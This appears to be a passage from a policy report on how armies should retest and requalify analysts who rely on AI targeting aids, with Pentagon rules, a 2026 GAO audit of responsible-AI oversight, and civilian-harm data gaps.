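A live review finds a change only after analysts have accepted more errors. Some changes are predictable enough that the army should test before they take effect.

| Change | Why the old rates may not hold | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Analysts look for the old version's faults | Replay the new version's own errors |
| New task | Both the aid's errors and the evidence are different | Full test |
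| Faster tempo | Less time to check each label | Similar cases at the new pace |
| New approval rule | Accepting or rejecting becomes easier | Similar cases under the new rule, with commanders |

The full test takes 30 analysts nearly seven hours each, so an army that receives a new model every month can't repeat it each time. A smaller retest might give ten analysts six wrong labels each, which takes about two hours per person. If each analyst's responses have a correlation of 0.1, the 60 responses carry as much information as 40 independent ones. The retest would usually detect a rise in the acceptance of wrong labels from 10 to 30 per cent, but would usually miss a rise from 10 to 15. That may be acceptable after a minor update if the live reviews continue.

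Analysts can slip into bad habits gradually, without an update or a new order to set off any of these triggers, so crews also need periodic requalification. Airport security has a precedent. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have shown that screeners need recurrent computer-based training to maintain high detection performance, and international regulations require it.

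Patriot crews used to qualify by performing routine drills. A useful requalification would also include plausible wrong labels and a period with the aid switched off. A pass mark will misjudge some people. If analysts pass by accepting no more than four of 20 wrong labels, someone who accepts 10 per cent of wrong labels in the long run would fail about 4 per cent of the time, and someone who accepts 30 per cent would pass about 24 per cent of the time. People also prepare for examinations, so a pass shows how well an analyst performs when she is trying, which may be much better than how she performs on an ordinary night shift.

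### What US rules require after fielding

The Department of Defense's operational test manual requires AI testing to continue into operations. Programme managers must set the criteria that will trigger further operational testing after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the system's design or environment, and list the measures testers must re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. Test organisations must also help detect *data drift*, where the data a system receives in use come to differ from its training data. They must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

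These duties are sensible, but they mostly concern the machine, and they don't cover chatbots. The monitoring provisions don't specifically require anyone to record how often operators accept wrong advice in live use, or to retest when a commander changes the approval rules. An official could count a faster tempo as a change in the "environment", but isn't clearly required to. Returning to an earlier version also creates a problem for operators, who may have spent months learning the newer version's faults.

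The Pentagon's broader policy on responsible AI encourages real-time monitoring, but it is a memo and "not a department instruction", as Alissa Czyz, who directed an audit of it, told NPR in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. The sample is too small to estimate how much military AI will go unmonitored, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

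### Who could do the measuring

That audit was GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. They described the Responsible AI Division as the office assigned to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

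Three people can't review live decisions from 378 uses of AI, and they aren't expected to. The Pentagon leaves most of the implementation to the armed services and its other agencies, and the division supplies guidance and coordination. But the council through which these bodies share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete.

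GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed since the report. An older GAO recommendation is better evidence of delay, because it asked for a timeline for fully defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce and was still open in September 2025.

Reviewers would also need to know what was at the places the military struck. The civilian-harm data platform that lost its funding could have helped. According to the DoD Inspector General's May review (2026), it would have stored reports in a standard form, and the Army had completed three of five preliminary releases. The platform was due on 1 October 2025. The Army also stopped funding instructors for its red-team course. Red teams challenge a plan from outside and were meant partly to prevent mistaken target identification,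 so they would have been natural candidates to review AI recommendations.

The platform alone would not have measured reliance, because it covered only harm to civilians. It would have missed a wasted strike on an empty building and every wrong recommendation that analysts rejected. Reviewers could still have matched its records to the aid's log to find errors that analysts had accepted and the unit had never discovered. At the congressional hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual casualty reports state whether AI was involved. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. His proposal comes closer to providing the data needed to forecast reliance, provided that the reviews include strikes nobody has complained about and targets that analysts refused.

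The Joint Staff disputed parts of the inspector general's account and said that the Pentagon's components were still meeting their legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. The Pentagon's policy chief said reviews were under way but did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law. The inspector general left the recommendation unresolved.
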